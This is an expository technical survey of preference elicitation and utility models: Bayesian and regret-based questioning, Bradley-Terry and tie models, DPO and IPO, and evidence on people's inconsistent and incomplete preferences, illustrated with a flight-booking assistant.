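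Asking the user one more question, whether they prefer A or B, removes the remaining regret. The user prefers B if the weight of price is below about 0.36, and A if it is above. Whichever flight the user chooses is the best of the three at every weight that is still possible, so the assistant can book the right flight without knowing whether the weight is 0.4 or 0.6. Asking the user to choose between A and C would be useless, because A is better at every weight from 0.2 to 0.6.

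An additive utility also allows shorter questions. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) describes each option by only a few attributes and assumes that the user compares the options using only the terms for those attributes. The assistant could ask the user to choose between "$300 and 5 hours" and "$400 and 3 hours" without giving a departure time. But the answer from the user who sleeps through overnight flights would depend on the departure time they imagined.

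Keeping only the utilities that fit every answer works badly if the user makes mistakes. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) assumes that the user has one true utility function and that no answer is wrong. If a user whose price weight is really 0.6 picks B by accident, the assistant rules out the true weight and books B, which leaves the user 0.22 worse off. Viappiani lists this inability to handle noisy answers as a limitation of the regret approach.

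### Using probabilities instead

A Bayesian learner gives each possible utility function a probability and updates these probabilities after every answer, so a mistaken answer makes the user's true utility function seem less likely but doesn't rule it out. The learner recommends the flight with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two possible weights for price, 0.2 and 0.6. Flight A then has an expected utility of 0.64, B has 0.60 and C has 0.40, so the assistant would book A. Before booking, it can calculate whether asking the user to choose between A and B would help. Suppose users answer such questions correctly 90 percent of the time.

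- If the user chooses B, the probability that the weight is 0.2 rises to 0.9. The assistant books B, with an expected utility of 0.76.
- If the user chooses A, the probability that the weight is 0.6 rises to 0.9. The assistant books A, with an expected utility of 0.624.

Both answers are equally likely, so asking raises the expected utility from 0.64 to 0.692. The question's expected value of information is the difference, 0.052. If the user's time and patience are worth more than that, the assistant should book A without asking. Asking the user to choose between A and C still has no value, since the user prefers A at both weights.

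This calculation covers only the next question. A question with little value by itself may make a later one more useful, but Viappiani notes that planning the whole sequence is impractical except in trivial cases.

The Bayesian choice also depends on the initial probabilities. If the assistant began by thinking that a weight of 0.2 was four times as likely as 0.6, it would book B without asking anything, because B's expected utility would be 0.72 and A's 0.652. Minimax regret would still recommend A. The Bayesian method makes better use of accurate prior information, but inaccurate information also affects it more.

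### Language models that ask the questions

Recent systems mostly use the Bayesian version of the loop but differ in what each question is meant to reveal. *VISTA* (2026) infers a user's values from a few survey answers to steer a language model. It chooses the question that should reveal most about the user's answers to a set of target questions, rather than the one that most reduces uncertainty about the user's values in general. It stops when the best remaining question would reveal less than a set fraction of what the best first question offered, so the number of questions varies between users.

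Other systems get more information from each answer. In Grillo and Zappalà (2026), *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation*, the user puts a few options in order and places blank cards between them, using more cards for a bigger gap in preference. Each short session starts from what the system learned in the previous one. In simulations with 768 configurations, the learned utilities were more accurate with the blank cards than with order alone, and accuracy stayed good when some answers were inconsistent.

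*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with an explicit utility function. The utility is a weighted sum, and the system keeps 200 candidate sets of weights with a probability for each. It considers several types of question, including pairwise choices and questions about which of two attributes matters more, and picks the question that should most reduce uncertainty about how the user ranks the options. The language model puts that question into words and converts the user's free-text remarks into evidence about the weights. The system keeps preferences that a sum cannot represent in a separate list of rules, and a hard rule excludes any option that breaks it.

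Tiwari and colleagues tested the system on five types of simulated investor choosing from 75 portfolios. After one question, the average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 and 0.651 for two earlier systems. After five questions it was 0.038, more than 90 percent lower than for either of the others. Language models that asked questions without an explicit utility function came closer to the system's performance, and matched its speed for some investors.

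Most of the full system's early advantage came from starting with data from a survey of real investors and looking for relevant attributes during the conversation, not from better questions. A version that did both but asked only for pairwise choices began at almost the same regret, 0.279, while versions that lacked one or both features began above 0.44. The variety of questions helped in the first few turns, but for two of the five investors the full system's regret later fluctuated, while the pairwise version's regret fell more steadily and ended lower.

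Another language model played the investors, each with a hidden utility function that was a weighted sum. The test therefore shows how quickly the system finds the weights when utility is additive, but not whether real investors' utilities are additive.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) reports a test of linear utility functions with real people. The researchers learned a function for each participant and then asked ten more randomly chosen questions. On average, the functions predicted 75.8 percent of the answers correctly. The test was strict because when a participant answered "too close to call", the prediction counted as correct only if the two options had exactly equal utilities. The wrong predictions could be due to such near-ties, careless answers, imprecise weights or preferences that no additive utility fits,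 and ten answers per person are too few to tell these explanations apart.

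## Fitting utilities to inconsistent answers

A user who picks flight A over flight B on Monday may pick B when offered the same two tickets on Friday. No utility function fits both answers, because u(A) cannot be both higher and lower than u(B). Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' experiment in Zurich showed that such reversals are normal. A learner therefore usually assumes that the user's utilities stay fixed and that each answer includes some noise.

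### From noise to the Bradley–Terry model

In a random utility model, the user picks A over B when u(A) + ε(A) is larger than u(B) + ε(B). The ε terms are random errors that change with every answer. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) include these errors in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* because someone who simply followed a utility function would always make the same choice in the same situation.

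How often the user picks A depends on how the errors vary. The Bradley–Terry model follows if they are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of an error below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Let d = u(A) − u(B). The user picks A if ε(B) is below ε(A) + d, and when ε(A) equals x this happens with probability exp(−exp(−x − d)). Averaging over all values of x, with t standing for exp(−x), gives

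P(A over B) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t) · exp(−t · exp(−d)) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, σ(d). It is 0.5 when the two flights are equally good, 0.73 when A is ahead by 1 unit and 0.88 when A is ahead by 2. The size of the errors sets the unit. Doubling the noise has the same effect on the answers as halving the strength of the preferences, so the learner cannot distinguish a noisier user from one with weaker preferences.

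To fit the utilities, the learner looks for the numbers that make the recorded answers most probable. In practice it maximises the logarithm of that probability, which is a sum with one term per answer:

L = Σ log σ(u(chosen) − u(rejected)).

Suppose the user picks A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons. Then L = 73 log σ(d) + 27 log(1 − σ(d)), which is highest when σ(d) = 0.73, so d is about 1. During fitting, each answer raises the chosen flight's score and lowers the rejected flight's score by the probability the model gave the opposite answer. When d is about 1, the 73 answers for A raise A's score by 0.27 each and the 27 answers for B lower it by 0.73 each. These changes cancel, so the score stops changing.

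The likelihood L does not always determine the utilities. Adding 5 to every utility leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the learner has to fix one option's utility arbitrarily, as Zeng and colleagues point out. If the user picks A every time, L keeps rising as the utility difference d grows, so no finite utilities fit best. The learner then has to stop fitting early or penalise large utilities.

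### What the formula adds to the axioms

In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of choosing A over B are exp(d), where d is the utility of A minus the utility of B. Utility differences add along a chain of options, so the odds multiply. If the user chooses A over B and B over C with probability 0.73 each, the odds are 2.7 each time. The odds of choosing A over C must be 2.7 × 2.7 = 7.3, a probability of 0.88. Transitivity alone implies that A ranks above C, but doesn't determine how often the user will choose A.

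Several conditions lie between these two. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, compares three of them using an example in which A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.8.

| Condition | Probability that A beats C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 0.5 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | More than 0.6, the smaller of the two |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | More than 0.8, the larger of the two |
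| Bradley–Terry model | Exactly 0.86 |

Strong stochastic transitivity means that if a user chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then they choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two probabilities. Any model in which the choice probability rises with the difference in utility has this property, because the difference between A and C is at least as large as the difference between A and B or between B and C. If the first two probabilities are both 0.73, the third is 0.88 with a logistic noise curve and 0.89 with a normal one. Switching between such curves therefore won't help fit a user who violates strong stochastic transitivity.

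People do violate strong stochastic transitivity. He and Natenzon describe an experiment by Tversky and Russo (1969), in which prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85 percent of the time against a rectangle of similar shape, but only 67 percent of the time against one of a different shape. They chose between the two equal rectangles 50–50, so strong stochastic transitivity would require them to pick the larger rectangle at least 85 percent of the time in both cases.

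If each pair appears equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit to these percentages predicts 78 percent instead of 85 and 74 percent instead of 67. It also predicts that the differently shaped rectangle beats the one of equal size 57 percent of the time. The model has no separate parameter for how hard a comparison is, so the fit represents the difficulty as a difference in size.

The same pattern appears with lotteries. In an experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), 21 students choosing between two lotteries picked each about equally often. When offered a third lottery that was plainly better than one of the two, they chose it over that one 95 percent of the time, but over the other only 78 percent of the time.

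He and Natenzon address this by dividing the difference in utility by a distance between the options, so that choices between unlike options are closer to 50–50. They prove that some utilities and distances fit a set of pairwise probabilities if and only if those probabilities satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity. This condition is still restrictive. If A beats B and B beats C 95 percent of the time each, weak stochastic transitivity would be satisfied if A beat C 51 percent of the time, but the moderate form requires at least 95 percent.

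### Menus with near-duplicates

With more than two flights on the menu, Gumbel errors imply that the probability of choosing A is exp(u(A)) divided by the sum of exp(u(X)) over every flight X on the menu. The odds of A against C are then exp(u(A) − u(C)), regardless of which other flights are on the menu. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, concerns menus, unlike the independence conditions for lotteries and attributes.

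The Bradley–Terry formula predicts choices poorly when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a user finds flights A and C equally good and picks each half the time. The airline then also lists the same seat on A for a few dollars less, which adds 0.1 units of utility. The formula predicts that C's share falls from 50 to 32 percent, and that the user picks the cheaper listing over the original only 52 percent of the time. A real user would almost always pick the cheaper listing over the original, and would find the choice between the cheaper listing and C nearly as hard as before.

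The nested logit model handles this by letting similar options share most of their error, since whatever makes the user favour A today also makes them favour its copy. When the user chooses between two options in the same group, the model divides the difference in utility by a number between 0 and 1. If that number is 0.02, the user picks the cheaper copy over the original 99 percent of the time and over C 52 percent of the time. From the full menu, the user picks C 48 percent of the time and the original A almost never.

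An assistant can observe such a violation only if it shows more than two flights at a time. The assumption also matters when people rank several options. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the Plackett–Luce model as the extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best option from the full list, then of the best from the rest, and so on, and uses the same formula for each choice.

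### Reward models for language models

Reward models for chatbots use the same likelihood. For a prompt x and a reply y, a neural network computes a score r(x, y), and training maximises the sum of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). Only score differences between replies to the same prompt affect this sum.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to maximise the average score of its replies minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the chatbot's reply probabilities differ from the original ones. The best solution multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two replies were equally likely at first and their scores differ by 1. The higher-scoring reply then gets 73 percent of their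 combined probability if β = 1, and 88 percent if β = 0.5. The chatbot's behaviour therefore depends on how far apart the scores are, as well as on their order.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model by using this solution in reverse. If the chatbot's probabilities π are the best response to some reward and π₀ are the original ones, the reward must have been

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

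where Z(x) is the rescaling factor for the prompt. The second term is the same for both replies, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains depends only on the chatbot's own probabilities, and training can adjust those directly. For example, if training doubles the probability of the chosen reply and halves that of the rejected one, the ratio between them has changed by a factor of 4. With β = 1, this corresponds to a prediction that people prefer the chosen reply 80 percent of the time.

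DPO still assigns each reply one number and assumes that odds multiply along a chain. Raheja and Pochhi distinguish two approximations in the usual method. One replaces pairwise preferences with individual scores, and the other relies on a reward model to score replies unlike any in its training data. DPO removes only the reliance on a separate reward model. When a user picks A in every recorded comparison, the DPO likelihood also still pushes the ratio of probabilities towards infinity.

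Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic likelihood with a squared error that pulls the gap between two replies' scores towards 1. If only 73 percent of answers favour one reply, the contrary answers reduce the gap to 0.46. This stops scores from growing without limit, but it also changes how preferences combine. If 73 percent prefer A to B and 73 percent prefer B to C, the two gaps add up to 0.92, which corresponds to 96 percent preferring A to C, compared with 88 percent under Bradley–Terry.

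### If the curve is wrong but a ranking exists

Bradley–Terry scores can rank the options correctly even if the probability of choosing A over B rises with A's utility minus B's along a curve that isn't logistic. They do so if every pair appears equally often and there are enough answers. The maximum-likelihood scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so options with higher scores have more wins. Under strong stochastic transitivity, a better option does at least as well as a worse one against every rival, so it also wins at least as often in total.

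*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* calls this preservation of the ranking "order consistency". Since the ranking is enough to pick the best reply, the paper proposes replacing the Bradley–Terry objective with an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a reply will win or lose. It compares the two approaches in more than 12,000 experimental setups.

| Use of the scores | Does it survive a wrong curve? |
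|---|---|
| Pick the best flight from a menu | Yes |
| Predict which of two flights the user will choose more often | Yes |
| Predict how often | No |
| Infer A against C from A against B and B against C | Only a lower limit, from strong stochastic transitivity |
| Average the scores over a standby ticket's outcomes | No |
| Set the scores against a penalty, as in chatbot training | No |

Averaging the scores is unsafe even if the curve is exactly logistic, because the scores reflect how reliably the user chooses rather than how much risk they would accept. Giving ties a separate probability or allowing circular preferences requires changing more than the curve.

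### A second sum, over time

When the options are clips of behaviour, such as two short videos of a robot, many learners give each time step a reward, score each clip by the sum of its rewards, and put the difference between the two sums into the Bradley–Terry formula. Christiano and colleagues made this method popular in 2017. Adding rewards across time steps, like adding scores for a flight's price and duration, needs its own axioms.

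The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms only guarantee a utility for each complete course of events. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) add memorylessness, the assumption that what has already happened does not change the ranking of what may follow. Each step then has a reward and a multiplier on the utility of everything after it. For a traveller who stops caring about comfort after missing a connection, the missed connection might have a reward of −5 and a multiplier near 0. Making utility a plain sum of rewards requires a stronger axiom, which forces every multiplier to be 1.

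Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state such an axiom in terms of coin tosses. Let t be an hour's queue at the airport, and let g and h be a pleasant and a miserable journey. Compare two even gambles:

- the queue followed by g, or h without a queue
- the queue followed by h, or g without a queue

Both gambles have the same chance of a queue and the same chance of each journey. They differ only in which journey the queue precedes, and the axiom requires indifference. Setting the average utilities equal gives

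u(t, g) − u(g) = u(t, h) − u(h),

so the queue changes utility by the same amount whatever comes next. That amount is its reward. If doing nothing has utility 0, removing the steps one at a time turns the utility of the whole journey into the sum of its rewards. Bowling and colleagues' general axiom also allows a discount on later steps, and they prove that, with the other four, it is both necessary and sufficient. A traveller for whom a queue before a miserable journey is the last straw violates the undiscounted version.

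Without the extra axiom, utility can still be written as a sum by defining the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings. But that reward may depend on everything that came before, so the learner gains nothing. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lists reasons why people's judgements might depend on the past. They may want things done in a certain order, or an early event may affect their mood and change how they rate what follows. *Preference Transformer* (2023) therefore uses rewards that depend on the history and gives some steps more weight than others.

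### Knox and colleagues' test

Even someone who judges complete journeys by their sum of rewards may not judge clips that way, since a clip stops before the journey ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a speeding car. In one clip, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because only the scrape is penalized, yet most people would presumably prefer the second.

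Their alternative is that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Let V(s) be the total reward that an ideal driver could still collect from situation s. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)).

Suppose every step has a reward of −1 until the car reaches its goal. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2. The first has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, since the car has taken two steps and needs two more to get back. The sum-of-rewards model predicts an even split between the clips, and the regret model predicts a preference for the one where the car approaches its goal.

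To compare the models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The participants played the game and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing "can't tell" answers and people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because they had set the rewards, they could calculate each clip's sum of rewards and regret exactly.

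The table gives each model's average loss on answers held back from fitting (lower is better). The last column converts the loss into the probability the model typically gave to the answer a person chose.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Even split on every pair | 0.69 | 50% |
| Sum of rewards | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicts the answers better than the sum of rewards does, but most of the variation remains unexplained. A more direct test is to compare pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward. Within these groups, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to its start, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3, which the sum-of-rewards model cannot explain.

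Knox and colleagues also used the answers to learn the rewards from scratch. Both models led to near-optimal driving with large shares of the data, but the regret model succeeded more often when they split the data into sets of roughly 18 to 90 answers. They had collected some of the clips specifically to help the sum-of-rewards model, which did worse than random driving without them. These results all come from one small map, where people could see what good driving would be. The regret model assumes that people can recognize good behavior, which is less plausible when they don't understand the task.

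### What a sum cannot recover

Knox and colleagues also prove that comparisons of summed rewards can leave the best behaviour undetermined, even with unlimited data. Suppose a safe action yields 0, and a risky one is equally likely to yield a win or a loss, where the loss is 10 and the size of the win is unknown. A person who judges clips by their sums without error prefers winning to safety and safety to losing whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but the risk is worth taking only if it is worth 11. The flight assistant had the same problem with standby tickets, because a ranking of outcomes does not determine choices between gambles. If the person's choices had logistic noise, the size of the win could in theory be inferred from how often they chose it over safety, but they would do so 99.988 percent of the time for a win of 9 and 99.998 percent for a win of 11.

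Comparisons between clips of equal length also can't show whether a constant has been added to the reward of every step, which matters in tasks that can end early. If each step has a reward of −1, adding 2 makes it 1, and the best plan changes from reaching the goal quickly to never reaching it.

If people compare clips by regret, unlimited comparisons are enough to determine the best behaviour. The proof assumes only that people choose the clip with lower regret more than half the time and split evenly when regrets are equal, so their choices need not follow a logistic curve.

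Learners that assume people compare sums of reward have worked well, even though people may judge by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. If people judge by regret, such a learner fits the negative of each step's regret. The best action in any situation then has a value of 0 and every other action has a negative value, so maximising the sum still leads to the best actions.

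Small errors in the fitted values can spoil this. If the values around some loop add up to slightly more than 0, a program that maximises the sum will circle for ever. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the program will end the task even when it should carry on. In 1,080 simulated runs, maximising the sum and taking the highest-valued action gave different results 75 times, and 73 of those differences were in the direction the loop sums imply.

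The same reading applies to chatbots, where each reply in a comparison is a clip with one step. If the score learned from these comparisons is a reward for that step alone, choosing the highest-scoring reply ignores the rest of the conversation. If people judge by regret, the score already reflects where the conversation can go from there, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct.

### Objections and later work

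Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that regret requires the person judging to have correct beliefs about how the world works. In their example, a robot looks for treasure on a grid. A person who wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right may prefer a move to the left. A learner that is given the grid's true layout, and is built on the assumption that the person knows it too, will infer that the left edge itself is rewarding.

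Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a clip by its sum of rewards plus the person's own estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow. The learner fits the rewards and the estimate separately, so a mistaken belief affects the estimate rather than the rewards. They prove that the rewards then represent the person's real goals if a reward function can represent those goals and the person ranks clips by the futures they imagine after them. Their evidence for the method comes from simulations, so we don't yet know whether it fits people's answers better than regret does. Knox and colleagues' experiment cannot settle this, because its participants had learned the rules and every move had a predictable result.

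Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried training people to follow a preference model instead of changing the model to fit people. They taught ten people to compare sums of rewards and ten others to compare regrets, and each group's answers moved significantly towards the model it had learned. In a follow-up that taught the method in one game and tested it in another, only the training in sums had a significant effect. Even so, people without this training fitted the regret model better than the group trained in sums fitted the sum-of-rewards model.

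Among recent methods, *SP3O* (2026) falls between the sum-of-rewards and regret models because it includes an estimate of the value of actions without making all of the regret model's assumptions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares complete runs instead of clips. If two runs start in the same situation, reach an end and involve no chance, nothing remains to be estimated, and the two models make the same predictions. However, a preference between two long runs gives little indication of which steps caused it.

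## When the user has no preference to report

In a forced choice, a user must pick one of two flights even if they find them equally good or cannot compare them. If users in both situations pick at random, their choices split evenly and the learner gives the two flights the same score. But the user who cannot compare the flights violates completeness, while the indifferent user may violate transitivity if indifference does not carry over from one pair of flights to the next.

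It also takes many forced choices to detect an even split. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates that reliably telling a 56 percent preference from a 50 percent one takes about 730 of them. With an "equal" or "cannot say" button, a user can report having no preference in one answer.

### Differences too small to notice

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, objected to the assumption that indifference is transitive, because people cannot tell very similar utilities apart. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes Luce's example. Someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is given 401 cups, whose sugar content rises from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, and so is indifferent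 between them. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, despite preferring the first.

Luce's alternative is the semiorder, in which a person prefers one option to another only if it is better by more than some threshold. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that preferences over a finite set of options form a semiorder if and only if there are a utility function u and a positive threshold δ such that

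A ≻ B exactly when u(A) > u(B) + δ.

If a user ignores price differences of up to $10 between otherwise identical tickets, their preferences form a semiorder, with minus the price as the utility and a threshold δ of 10. The preferences of a user who ignores differences of up to 5 percent also form a semiorder, because a fixed percentage is a fixed distance on a logarithmic scale.

Semiorders satisfy three conditions. No option is better than itself. If W ≻ X and Y ≻ Z, then W ≻ Z or Y ≻ X, because whichever of W and Y has the higher utility beats both X and Z. And if W ≻ X and X ≻ Y, then any other option Z loses to W or beats Y. For example, suppose the $300 ticket beats the $312 one, which beats the $324 one. Any ticket above $310 loses to the $300 one, and any ticket below $314 beats the $324 one, so no ticket ties with both the $300 and $324 ones.

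An assistant can therefore still chain this user's strict preferences, but not their ties. If the user is forced to choose, ties appear as even splits, and a model fitted to those choices chains them automatically. Suppose the user splits evenly between $300 and $306 tickets and between $306 and $312 tickets, but always takes the $300 ticket over the $312 one. In the Bradley–Terry model, the two even splits imply an even split between $300 and $312 as well. If each pair appears equally often, the best fit predicts that the user will choose the cheaper ticket 68 percent of the time when the difference is $6 and 82 percent of the time when it is $12. The scores still rank the tickets correctly, so the assistant books the right one, but it wrongly expects the user to notice a $6 difference.

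### Models with a third answer

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties long before developers used it to train chatbots. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two best-known versions. In one of them, Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference between two options is below a threshold α. Their model is a semiorder with logistic noise. If d is the utility of A minus that of B, the judge picks A with probability σ(d − α), picks B with probability σ(−d − α), and otherwise declares a tie.

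Davidson's 1970 model keeps the Bradley–Terry odds of A against B, exp(d), and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. The answers "A", "B" and "equal" then have probabilities in the ratio exp(d/2) : exp(−d/2) : 2ν, where ν controls how common ties are. The table uses parameter values that make equally good options tie half the time in both models, as Chen and colleagues do.

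| Lead of A (d) | Rao–Kupper: A, tie, B | Davidson: A, tie, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 1 | 48%, 42%, 11% | 39%, 47%, 14% |
| 2 | 71%, 25%, 4% | 53%, 39%, 7% |

Whether a learner can safely discard ties depends on the model. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that Davidson's model splits into two steps. The first determines whether the judge picks a winner, and the second determines which option wins, using the usual logistic formula. Dropping the ties therefore leaves ordinary Bradley–Terry data. The Rao–Kupper model does not split this way. Under that model, when A leads by 2, A wins 94 percent of the decisive answers, and a Bradley–Terry learner that saw only those answers would estimate the lead at 2.8.

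Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous chatbots, has instead counted a tie as half a win for each side, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). If Davidson's model is right and ν is set as in the table, this halves every difference in utility. At a lead of 2, A gets 53 percent from wins and about 20 percent from its half of the ties. The total, 73 percent, corresponds to a lead of only 1.

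These choices affect a lot of data. *TODO* (2024) reports that 29.4 percent of one published set of Chatbot Arena conversations were ties. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found roughly 30 to 40 percent ties in three other sets from the same site, which total about 160,000 comparisons.

Developers often discard such pairs before training. Chen and colleagues tested this practice on translation and summarisation. Adding near-ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better reply labelled as the winner, made results worse. Labelling the same pairs as ties and using either tie model avoided this decline and kept the trained model closer to its original behaviour. They used automatic scores to identify the near-ties, so the experiment does not show what happens with ties that people report.

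A tie between two replies is also weak evidence of how the chatbots that wrote them compare. Tang and colleagues found that four rating systems predicted later comparisons 0.5 to 3 percent better, in relative terms, when they ignored ties in updating the ratings. Ties were over a third more likely on the easiest questions and on the most objective ones, where any competent chatbot gives the same answer. They depended little on how close the two ratings were. Lee, however, found more ties between chatbots when one beat the other by only a narrow margin in direct comparisons. Neither result is a problem for a learner that models one person's taste in replies, because the tie concerns only the two replies on the screen.

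People also report ties when real goods are at stake. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), 138 people could choose as many items as they liked from menus of gift-card pairs worth £20. Anyone who chose everything on the menu used for payment received a random item from it, so participants with a favourite risked missing out on it if they claimed indifference. Participants still chose both options on 16 percent of two-item menus. Of the 100 whose choices came close to maximising a utility function, 83 percent were indifferent between at least two items. But participants might also have chosen both items when they could not compare them.

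### The small-improvement test

Suppose the user will not choose between flight A and flight C, the $200 one that leaves at dawn. The assistant can test for indifference by improving one flight slightly, say by taking a few dollars off C. A user who was indifferent between A and C would prefer the cheaper C to A. If the user still cannot choose, they were not indifferent in the sense that a weak order requires.

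To show that a threshold doesn't explain why a user cannot rank A against C, the improvement to C has to be more than twice the threshold. Suppose the threshold is $10 and C costs $200. A $5 discount is too small for the user to notice. A $12 discount is noticeable, but A might be worth as much to the user as C would be at $194, which is within $10 of both $200 and $188. If C costs $176, no value for A is within $10 of both $176 and $200. So if a user prefers C at $176 to C at $188, and C at $188 to C at $200, but cannot rank A against any of them, the user's preferences do not form a semiorder.

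But the threshold may be larger for flights that differ in several ways. The user might have a definite preference between A and C but be unable to detect it, just as people struggle to compare the areas of rectangles with different shapes. In forced choices, this user looks the same as one with no preference. Both pick at random between A and C, and between A and the cheaper C, but nearly always take the cheaper C over the original. An ordinary utility function can produce this pattern in He and Natenzon's model, where choices between unlike options are noisier. The test therefore shows that the user cannot report a ranking, but it doesn't establish that the user has none.

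### How often people cannot say

Von Neumann and Morgenstern granted that it might be more realistic to allow that people may be unable to compare two options. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, measured how often this happens in an online study of over 1,300 people, 639 of them in the main sample. Participants compared gambles that paid one amount if a dictionary's word of the day on a future date was a verb, and another if it was not. They could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer that they did not know how they ranked them. Each person answered 50 such questions and also made forced choices between the gambles in the same 50 pairs.

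In such experiments, it is hard to decide what to pay someone who answers "I don't know". If the experimenter picks a gamble at random, people may give that answer because they like leaving the choice to chance. Nielsen and Rigotti instead used each person's answers to predict which gamble they would prefer in a new pair, and paid out that gamble. They left "I don't know" answers out of the prediction, so participants had a reason to give that answer when a guess would have made the prediction less accurate.

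In the main sample, 39 percent of people answered "I don't know" at least once, but only about 3 percent of all comparisons received that answer. The people who used it did so in 3.3 of their 50 comparisons on average, and nobody used it more than 17 times.

People distinguished "I don't know" from indifference. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93 percent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 percent answered "I don't know". They also tended to report indifference between similar gambles and incomparability between dissimilar ones. In a further experiment with 200 new participants, the researchers hid some payments or wrote them as awkward formulas.

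| Comparison | Ranked one higher | Ranked the same | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 or hidden amount x, against itself | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| $14 or x, against $8 or x | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| $14 or x, against $14 or another hidden amount y | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| Payments written as formulas (two pairs) | 39–46% | 6–11% | 48–51% |

With these more complex options, 76 percent answered "I don't know" at least once. This shows people use the answer when they lack the means to compare. It is weaker evidence of how often they lack preferences between options they understand, because here they either did not know what the gambles paid or had to do algebra to find out.

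Forced choice made the answers less consistent. Nielsen and Rigotti checked transitivity by linking each gamble to two reference gambles, and found violations in 4.0 percent of forced choices. When people could also answer "the same" or "I don't know", violations among their strict preferences fell to 1.7 percent, or 3.3 percent counting those that involve indifference. Only 29 percent of the forced-choice violations involved a pair that the person had elsewhere called equal or incomparable, compared with 22 percent of the consistent answers. Most of the inconsistency must therefore come from something else, such as noise or incompleteness that people do not recognise.

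Nielsen and Rigotti find some support for unrecognised incompleteness. When people had stated a strict preference, they still picked the other gamble in 14 percent of the corresponding forced choices. These reversals were most common on the pairs that other people said they could not rank, with correlations of about 0.8 across pairs. If every reversal counts as a sign of incompleteness, 98 percent of people have incomplete preferences. But a person with complete preferences and random errors would also reverse most often on hard pairs, so 98 percent is better read as an upper limit.

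Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choice probably approximates people's tastes fairly well when the options are simple. A learner that asks about sums of money therefore loses little by omitting an "I don't know" button. Choices between flights are less simple. "I don't know" answers were most common for gambles that differed a lot, and a flight that saves $100 but takes three hours longer involves a similarly large trade-off.

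The measured rate also depends on the method. Nielsen and Rigotti cite an experiment in which 35 percent of people paid a small fee to postpone choosing a headset, and another in which 87 percent ticked "not sure" somewhere on a list of prices.

### A set of utilities that must agree

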